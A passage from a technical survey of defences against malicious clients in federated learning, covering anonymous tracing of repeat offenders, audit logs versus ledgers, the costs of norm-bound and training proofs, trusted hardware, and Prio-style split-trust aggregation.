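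According to the description of enrolment, the issuer records each client's ID. With all the IDs, it could calculate $F_i(\xi)$ for each client and find out who used a pseudonym, so clients must trust it not to share the IDs with the server. The protocol also assumes that the server follows the rules, since a malicious server could blacklist honest clients. Lu and colleagues suggest that the issuer, the server and the clients jointly keep the blacklist and record every check, so that clients can audit it. Clients would also need a network such as Tor to hide their internet addresses.

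### Linking faults before naming the client

*VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) is designed to let a group identify a repeat offender, but only after enough faults. Each client splits its update between two servers that do not collude, and the servers jointly run PINE, an existing protocol that checks an exact $L_2$ bound on the hidden update.

At enrolment, the client chooses a secret number $u$ and gives the issuer $J = K^u$, where $K = g^{\kappa}$ is the public key of an identification committee. The issuer stores $J$ next to the client's name and signs a credential for $u$ without learning it. In each round, the client sends three things besides its update:

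- a pseudonym $N = \hat g^{\,u}$, where everyone derives $\hat g$ by hashing the details of the round,
- an encrypted tag $(R, S) = (g^{\rho},\, g^u Y^{\rho})$, where $\rho$ is a fresh random number and $Y = g^y$ is the public key of a tracing committee, and
- a proof that it holds a valid credential and used the same $u$ everywhere.

The proof also covers hashes of the two private messages, so a client cannot combine parts of different submissions. $N$ changes every round because $\hat g$ does. If a client submits two different updates in one round, both carry the same $N$, and the servers exclude them.

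A duplicate or an update that fails the norm check counts as a fault once both servers have signed a record of it in a public log. The tracing committee then opens the tag by calculating

$$U = \frac{S}{R^{\,y}} = g^u$$

Its members each hold a share of $y$, so none of them can do this alone. Every fault by the same client gives the same $U$, and the log keeps a count of that client's faults. After $q$ faults, the identification committee calculates $U^{\kappa} = K^u = J$, and the issuer uses $J$ to look up the client's name.

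In the toy group with $g = 2$ modulo 23, let $u = 3$, $y = 4$ and $\kappa = 6$. The client's tag is (9, 2) with $\rho = 5$ and (13, 6) with $\rho = 7$. Both tags open to $U = 8$, although they look unrelated. The identification committee then computes $8^6 = 13$, which equals the value $J = 18^3$ that the issuer stored.

The client's accepted updates stay anonymous even after the issuer has named it. Linking them to the client would require recognising that $U = g^u$ and $N = \hat g^{\,u}$ contain the same exponent, which is believed to be infeasible when nobody knows the logarithm of $\hat g$. For the same reason, the servers cannot use $U$ to turn the client away in the next round. In VeilFL, the group decides on any sanction once it knows the client's name, whereas WhiteCloak bars the client without identifying it.

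A client cannot clear its record by renewing its credential, because the issuer requires the same $J$. PINE occasionally fails to produce a proof for a valid update, but this causes no fault because it happens on the client's device before the client sends anything. Nobody can recheck a failed norm check from the log, because the private messages never appear there. If both servers lied, they could frame an honest client. Mishra and colleagues exclude this case, along with colluding servers, a dishonest issuer and clients that share credentials.

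Neither WhiteCloak nor VeilFL compares the contents of updates across rounds. They link only violations that a single-round check has already found, so a client whose backdoor stays within the norm bound never acquires a record. In principle, an anonymous client could prove that its new update is close to its last one without revealing which earlier commitment is its own. The server would put all accepted commitments into a Merkle tree, and the client would prove that one of them contains its credential secret and a similar update. The client would also have to reveal a one-time serial number for the old commitment, so that it could not reuse the same update in later comparisons.

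### Does the record need a ledger?

All of these methods need a reliable record of earlier rounds. In the simplest design, clients sign their commitments and the server signs a log of them. The clients' signatures prevent the server from inventing entries, but the server could show different logs to different clients. Hospital A might see a log that includes its commitment while hospital B sees one without it. Lesaignoux and colleagues' guarantee covers the complete final list of inputs for a round, so verifiers need to agree on that list before they can detect an omission. VeilFL assumes that everyone sees the same log.

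A distributed ledger is meant to provide this agreement. Many participants keep copies and follow common rules for accepting entries, so no single server can maintain two versions. In *ZK-HybridFL*, every honest participant's copy contains the same commitments, and programs on the ledger reject duplicates and invalid proofs. The system still relies on trust in a committee, which must approve each event before it can trigger such a program. If the committee has at least $3f + 1$ members and at most $f$ are dishonest, $f + 1$ signatures guarantee that at least one honest member approved the event.

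A small group can get most of this from a signed log. If twenty hospitals each keep a copy and compare the server's latest signed summary after every round, two different summaries for the same round prove that the server cheated. The main difference is that the hospitals discover conflicting versions afterwards, whereas a ledger should prevent them from becoming final. Public verification doesn't require a ledger either. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning*, any client on the network can check an accuracy proof with a public key, but it could do the same with a proof from an ordinary log.

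Permanent records make the privacy problem worse if they contain more than commitments. *ZK-HybridFL* stores every client's model, and according to its security analysis, an observer could use the published models to reconstruct training examples or test whether a particular record was in the training data. Storing only hiding commitments would avoid this, but the ledger would still show who took part in which rounds unless clients used changing pseudonyms.

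## What do these defences cost?

These defences can use computing time on the clients and the server, bandwidth, extra message exchanges, and storage, and can waste the work of honest clients whose updates the server rejects. Proofs about hidden updates mainly use computing time and bandwidth. Cross-round checks use little of either, but the server has to store past updates and may have to repeat many rounds of training.

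### Proving that an update is short enough

Zhu and colleagues compared RiseFL with three earlier systems on a laptop, using one processor thread for the client and one for the server. They assumed 100 clients, at most ten of them malicious, and 16 bits per parameter. The first five rows of the table show their results for one round. The last three rows come from the RoFL and EIFFeL teams' tests of their own systems.

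| System | Parameters | Clients | Hardware | Client time | Server time | Data per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | 100,000 | 100 | Laptop, one thread | 1,536 s | 19 s | 12,500 MB |
| RoFL | 100,000 | 100 | Laptop, one thread | 502 s | 8,563 s | 37 MB |
| ACORN | 100,000 | 100 | Laptop, one thread | 261 s | 5,091 s | 0.3 MB |
| RiseFL | 100,000 | 100 | Laptop, one thread | 9.3 s | 219 s | 3.5 MB |
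| RiseFL | 1,000,000 | 100 | Laptop, one thread | 79 s | 1,338 s | 31 MB |
| RoFL, own test | 262,000 | 1 | Cloud server, 16 virtual processors | 157 s | 19–20 s | 75 MB |
| RoFL, own test | 262,000 | 1 | Cloud server, 2 virtual processors | 514 s | – | 75 MB |
| EIFFeL, own test | 10,000 | 100 | Large cloud server | 11 s | – | 132 MB |

With 100,000 parameters, RiseFL's client was 28 times faster than ACORN's, 53 times faster than RoFL's and 164 times faster than EIFFeL's. With 1,000 parameters, its advantage over ACORN was smaller, at 1.6 seconds compared with 2.6, and its server was slower than ACORN's, at 77 seconds compared with 59. RiseFL needs about a thousand range proofs per client however small the model is. With a million parameters, the other three systems ran out of memory on the 16 GB laptop.

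In EIFFeL, clients do most of the work because they verify one another's updates. For a model with 10,000 parameters, each client needed 161 seconds for the protocol, 115 of them for verification, while local training took 7.6 seconds. EIFFeL's overhead also grows with the square of the number of clients if the share of malicious clients stays the same. RoFL and ACORN leave verification to the server. RoFL's server took 2.4 hours for one round on a single thread, but it can divide this work among many processors, whereas a phone running EIFFeL has to do its share itself.

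Figures from different tests are hard to compare. RoFL's client took 5 milliseconds per parameter on the laptop but 0.6 milliseconds in the test by Lycklama and colleagues, who used 16 virtual processors. For EIFFeL, the two tests differ by a factor of 15 in client time and more than nine in bandwidth at 10,000 parameters. Hardware only partly explains this. Zhu and colleagues wrote their own version of EIFFeL because its code was not public. They replaced Feldman's check values, which can reveal small parameters, with a safer but slower kind. Their clients also shared every bit of every parameter, to rule out values so large that the arithmetic would wrap around.

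### Compared with ordinary training

Lycklama and colleagues also measured complete training runs with 48 clients on four cloud servers, each with 36 virtual processors. The next table shows the results for an image classifier with 273,000 parameters, trained on CIFAR-10 for 160 rounds. They extrapolated the times and data volumes for the two full bounds from shorter runs.

| Method | Time per round | Data, all clients and rounds | Accuracy |
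|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation only | 21 s | 20 GB | 86% |
| $L_2$ bound | 2,250 s | 612 GB | 85% |
| $L_2$ bound, compressed updates | 208 s | 90 GB | 82% |
| $L_\infty$ bound | 2,216 s | 411 GB | 85% |
| $L_\infty$ bound, sampled entries | 131 s | 411 GB | 85% |

The full $L_2$ bound would extend training from about an hour to 100 hours, and each client would send almost 13 GB. A group of hospitals might accept this for a model that they train once. A phone may take part in only one round, so the roughly 80 MB for that round matters more than the total. Lycklama and colleagues compare this to a few minutes of high-definition video.

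The relative overhead was much smaller for a text model with 818,000 parameters. A round with secure aggregation alone took 881 seconds because this model needs far more training computation per parameter. The $L_2$ bound made each round six times as long, and the sampled $L_\infty$ bound made it 1.3 times as long. The time for a norm proof depends on the number of parameters, so the proof lengthens a round by a smaller proportion when a client has a large dataset or a model that is slow to train.

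The server can also reduce the delay by verifying one round's proofs while clients train for the next. It does not unmask the new sum until it has verified the old round's proofs. This overlap shortened training by 39% for the image model and 18% for the text model. If a proof is invalid, the server discards the new round and resets the model, losing one round of work.

### How many bytes per parameter?

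A Pedersen commitment on a typical elliptic curve takes 32 bytes, and an ordinary parameter takes 4. A client that commits to each parameter separately therefore sends eight times as much data:

| Parameters | Plain update | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4 MB | 32 MB |
| 7 billion | 28 GB | 224 GB |

Uploading 224 GB at 100 megabits per second takes five hours per round, compared with 37 minutes for the plain update. Zhu and colleagues measured 30.9 MB for a million parameters, which fits this estimate. If they counted a megabyte as $2^{20}$ bytes, the commitments take up 30.5 MB and the proofs the remaining 0.4 MB.

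A RoFL client sends 75 MB for 262,000 parameters, or about nine group elements per parameter. Two of these form the commitment pair, and the rest are the commitment to the square and the proofs that all these values are consistent with each other. With an $L_\infty$ bound, which needs no squares, the client sends about six elements per parameter, or 51 MB in total.

Smaller proofs exist, but they take longer to generate. For 8,192 parameters, RoFL's client takes 5.5 seconds to generate the 1,050 KB of proofs it sends. Lycklama and colleagues also tried Groth16, a proof system whose proofs are only 192 bytes. The client needed 610 seconds with Groth16, which also required a ten-minute setup beforehand by a party that everyone trusts.

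### Sending and proving less

**One commitment for the whole vector.** ACORN's commitment has the form

$$C = h^r\, g_1^{x_1} g_2^{x_2}\cdots g_d^{x_d}$$

with a separate public base $g_j$ for each parameter. It takes 32 bytes however large $d$ is. The client still sends its masked update, whose entries need a few extra bits so that the sum of all clients' values fits. With 16-bit parameters and 100 clients, that makes 23 bits per parameter, or about 20 GB for seven billion parameters instead of 224 GB. The computation does not shrink in the same way, because the client has to process every parameter to calculate $C$ and the proof. If ACORN's 261 seconds for 100,000 parameters grew in proportion, a client would need seven months for seven billion on the same laptop thread.

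In RoFL, proving the $L_\infty$ bound only for a random sample of entries weakens the guarantee but cuts the client's time for 262,000 parameters from 154 to 9 seconds and the server's time per client from 19 to 3 seconds. The amount of data hardly changes, because the range proofs were already short and the client still commits to every parameter.

The same idea can speed up checks of other computations. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) put the intermediate results of a model's calculation into a Merkle tree and open only some randomly chosen paths. This reduced proving time from minutes to milliseconds for an image classifier and the language model Llama-2-7B.

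**Compression.** Lycklama and colleagues let clients train a shorter vector $v$, which a fixed matrix $P$ expands into a full update:

$$w = w_0 + P\,v$$

The columns of $P$ are perpendicular and have length 1, so $Pv$ has the same length as $v$. A proof that $v$ satisfies the norm bound therefore also holds for the full update. For the image model in the table, 40,000 numbers replaced 273,000 parameters. This made each round eleven times faster than with the full $L_2$ bound, but the model can change only in the directions that $P$ allows, and accuracy fell by three percentage points. EIFFeL compressed a model of the same size to 10,000 numbers and lost about seven points.

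**Adapter layers.** LoRA, which trains small matrices added to a frozen model, reduces the size of the update without a random projection. A 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million parameters, while a rank-8 adapter for it has two 4,096-by-8 matrices with 65,536 parameters in total. A language model with seven billion parameters might have 32 layers with two such adapters each, so the client would train 4.2 million parameters. Committing to each of these separately takes 134 MB, compared with 224 GB for the full model. If RiseFL's time kept growing in proportion to the number of parameters, the norm proof would take about five and a half minutes on the laptop.

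*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) aims to keep proofs of the training itself under 250 KB for each adapter training step and under 3 MB for a whole pass through the data. These are design goals, not measurements. A client that sent a separate 250 KB proof for each of 300 steps would send 75 MB in total, so it would have to combine them.

### Extra messages and wasted work

In RoFL's basic version, a client can send its proof with its masked update, so the proof adds no extra exchange. Sampling and RiseFL's random vectors each add one exchange, because the random choice must come after the clients' commitments. The keys for the cancelling masks add only about 9 KB and 24 milliseconds per client per round in a group of 100. On phones, each extra exchange can be a greater burden than its computation alone, because the server must wait for slow clients, and some will lose their connection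 in the meantime.

If the server rejects an honest update, the client's work in training, generating a proof and uploading data is wasted. A norm bound wastes little of this work because honest clients scale down their updates to meet the bound. Filters that rank or group clients, such as NoV and FLDetector, waste more.

Lesaignoux and colleagues also warn that versions of their filter that always divide clients into two groups can exclude up to half of the clients when everyone is honest. The server can first test whether a single group fits the data better, but it must then prove the result of that test too. With 20 to 30 clients, generating and verifying the proofs for their protocol took minutes, not including the time needed to hide updates from the server.

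### Storing and repeating rounds

For cross-round checks, the server works with ordinary numbers and the clients do nothing extra. FLDetector calculates the predicted change once for all clients and compares it with each client's actual change. With $n$ clients, $d$ parameters and $N$ stored model changes, this takes on the order of

$$(n + N^2)\,d$$

multiplications per round, if the server recalculates its estimate of the Hessian each time. For 100 clients, a million parameters and $N = 10$, that is about 200 million, which a laptop can finish in about a second. The RiseFL server needed 22 minutes to check the norms of updates of this size. The clustering afterwards uses only one score per client, so its cost does not depend on the size of the model.

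Storage can be a bigger problem. FLDetector keeps each client's last gradient and ten pairs of global changes. In the same example, the gradients take 400 MB and the pairs 80 MB. With twenty hospitals training all seven billion parameters of a language model, the total would be about 1.1 TB. With a million phones and a model with a million parameters, the gradients alone would take 4 TB. SafeguardSGD stores two running totals per client, one for each window, so its client records take twice as much space as FLDetector's. Momentum moves this storage to the clients, which each keep one additional vector.

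If updates are hidden, the server has to store commitments to them instead. If each parameter has a separate commitment, the commitments for 100 clients and a million parameters take 3.2 GB. The server can also compare rounds using ACORN-style commitments, which take only 32 bytes per client, or 32 MB for a million clients. Each client must still keep its old update.

FLDetector's largest overhead is restarting training after it finds attackers. If it detects them in round 60 of a planned 160, the clients repeat 60 rounds, which adds 38% to the training. A false alarm adds as much work as a correct one. In Xie and colleagues' experiments on consistent attacks, all clients took part in the 300 detection rounds but only a tenth took part in each later round, so detection required as much client work as about 3,000 later rounds. The server can avoid the restart by ignoring flagged clients and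 continuing, as Dou and colleagues did, but any damage from earlier rounds then stays in the model until further training corrects it.

### Proving the training itself

A norm proof covers only the finished update, whereas a proof of training must cover every calculation that led to it. At almost 15 minutes per step, Kaizen would need three days to prove 300 training steps for an image classifier with ten million parameters. Verification can be slow even for very simple models. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes a classifier that distinguishes zeros from other digits. Training it took less than 20 seconds on one graphics processor, but verifying the training took hours.

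Clients can prove a model's performance on a few examples much faster:

- In *ZKP-FedEval* (2025), a client proves that the model's loss on its own data is below a threshold. This takes 0.4 to 0.5 seconds for a small digit classifier and about 0.12 seconds for a simpler model of human activity. The server verifies each digit proof in about 0.3 seconds.
- In *ZK-HybridFL*, clients prove results on a private validation batch. For a small recurrent network, this takes about 4.4 seconds per example on a graphics processor, or 44 seconds for a batch of ten. Verification takes milliseconds.

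These times are not comparable with those for norm proofs or proofs of training, because such proofs do not restrict the update itself.

Proofs for large language models have recently become much faster, at least for inference (running a finished model). In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described such proofs as thousands of times slower than inference. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that the model produced a given response.

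*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of about 72 times per graphics processor, rising to 94 times at the heaviest load. The test used Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token (a word or part of a word). The prover ran on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, and 24 processor cores, and handled about 110 tokens per second. A proof for 1,024 tokens was 18.8 MB and took about 17 seconds to check.

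If training had the same overhead, a client would need 72 minutes to prove one minute of training on the same hardware. It would probably need more, because training also includes the backward pass, which usually takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. FlashProve takes 39 minutes to commit to the model's weights, but this commitment then covers about 16 million requests. Full training changes the weights at every step, so the client could not reuse the commitment. Adapter training suits this kind of proof better, since most weights stay frozen and the client only has to commit to the small adapters again. Even so, FlashProve's prover needs about 290 GB of memory in addition to the graphics processor's 80 GB. That is more than a phone can provide, though a hospital could buy it.

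Random audits take far less computation than proofs where an auditor is allowed to see the data. Recomputing 5% of all training steps adds about 5% to the computation, while proving every step at FlashProve's overhead adds 7,100%. But audits protect less against attacks that last only one round.

### Trusted hardware

Operators can avoid most of this overhead by relying on hardware or institutions instead of proofs. On 2 October 2026, Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* announced Google's new federated learning system. The system moves computation from the devices to the server, which is meant to make training faster and more accurate and let more devices take part. It uses trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor whose contents the server's operator is not supposed to be able to read.

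Before a device sends data to a trusted execution environment, it can request an attestation, which is a statement containing a hash of the running program and signed with a key inside the processor. If the hash matches that of a published program, the device encrypts its data so that only that program can read it. Outsiders can inspect the published program to see how it uses the data and what it releases.

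Google's announcement is about privacy, but the same hardware would also make it easier to defend against Byzantine clients. A program in a protected environment can calculate medians, distances or FLDetector's predictions on readable updates without revealing them to the operator, and it needs no group element for each parameter. If the program also carries out the training, clients can no longer write their own updates, so an attacker has to poison the training data instead, as with a proof of training.

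Clients that rely on a trusted execution environment must trust the processor's manufacturer to protect its signing keys and to have designed the chip correctly. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from these environments by measuring memory access, timing or power consumption, and an operator with physical access to the machines is well placed to attempt this. Clients also depend on someone examining the published program, because an attestation proves which program is running but not that the program is harmless.

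### Splitting trust between two servers

Prio (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) replaces the trusted processor with a second server. Each client splits its numbers into two random shares and sends one to each server, along with shares of a proof that the numbers are in the permitted range. The servers exchange a few short messages to check the proof, add up their shares of all valid inputs and combine only the totals. EIFFeL uses the same kind of proof but has the clients do the second server's work, which explains much of its overhead.

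Prio needs no elliptic-curve commitments. With 64-bit arithmetic, one share of a million parameters takes 8 MB, compared with 32 MB for separate Pedersen commitments. The other share can be a short seed from which the second server generates the random numbers. The proof adds an amount that depends on the rule being checked. Internet standards researchers have specified a successor, Prio3, for sums, counts and histograms. PINE, the protocol that VeilFL uses to check an exact $L_2$ bound, extends the approach to long update vectors.

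The clients' privacy depends on the two servers not sharing what they receive. The result is correct only if both servers follow Prio's protocol, since either one could change its total undetected. AlphaFL's authentication codes prevent such changes but require more computation between the servers. Lycklama and colleagues report from conversations with companies that organisations have struggled to set up such two-party arrangements, even with an outside non-profit as the second party. A group of hospitals could give this role to a university or a public health agency.
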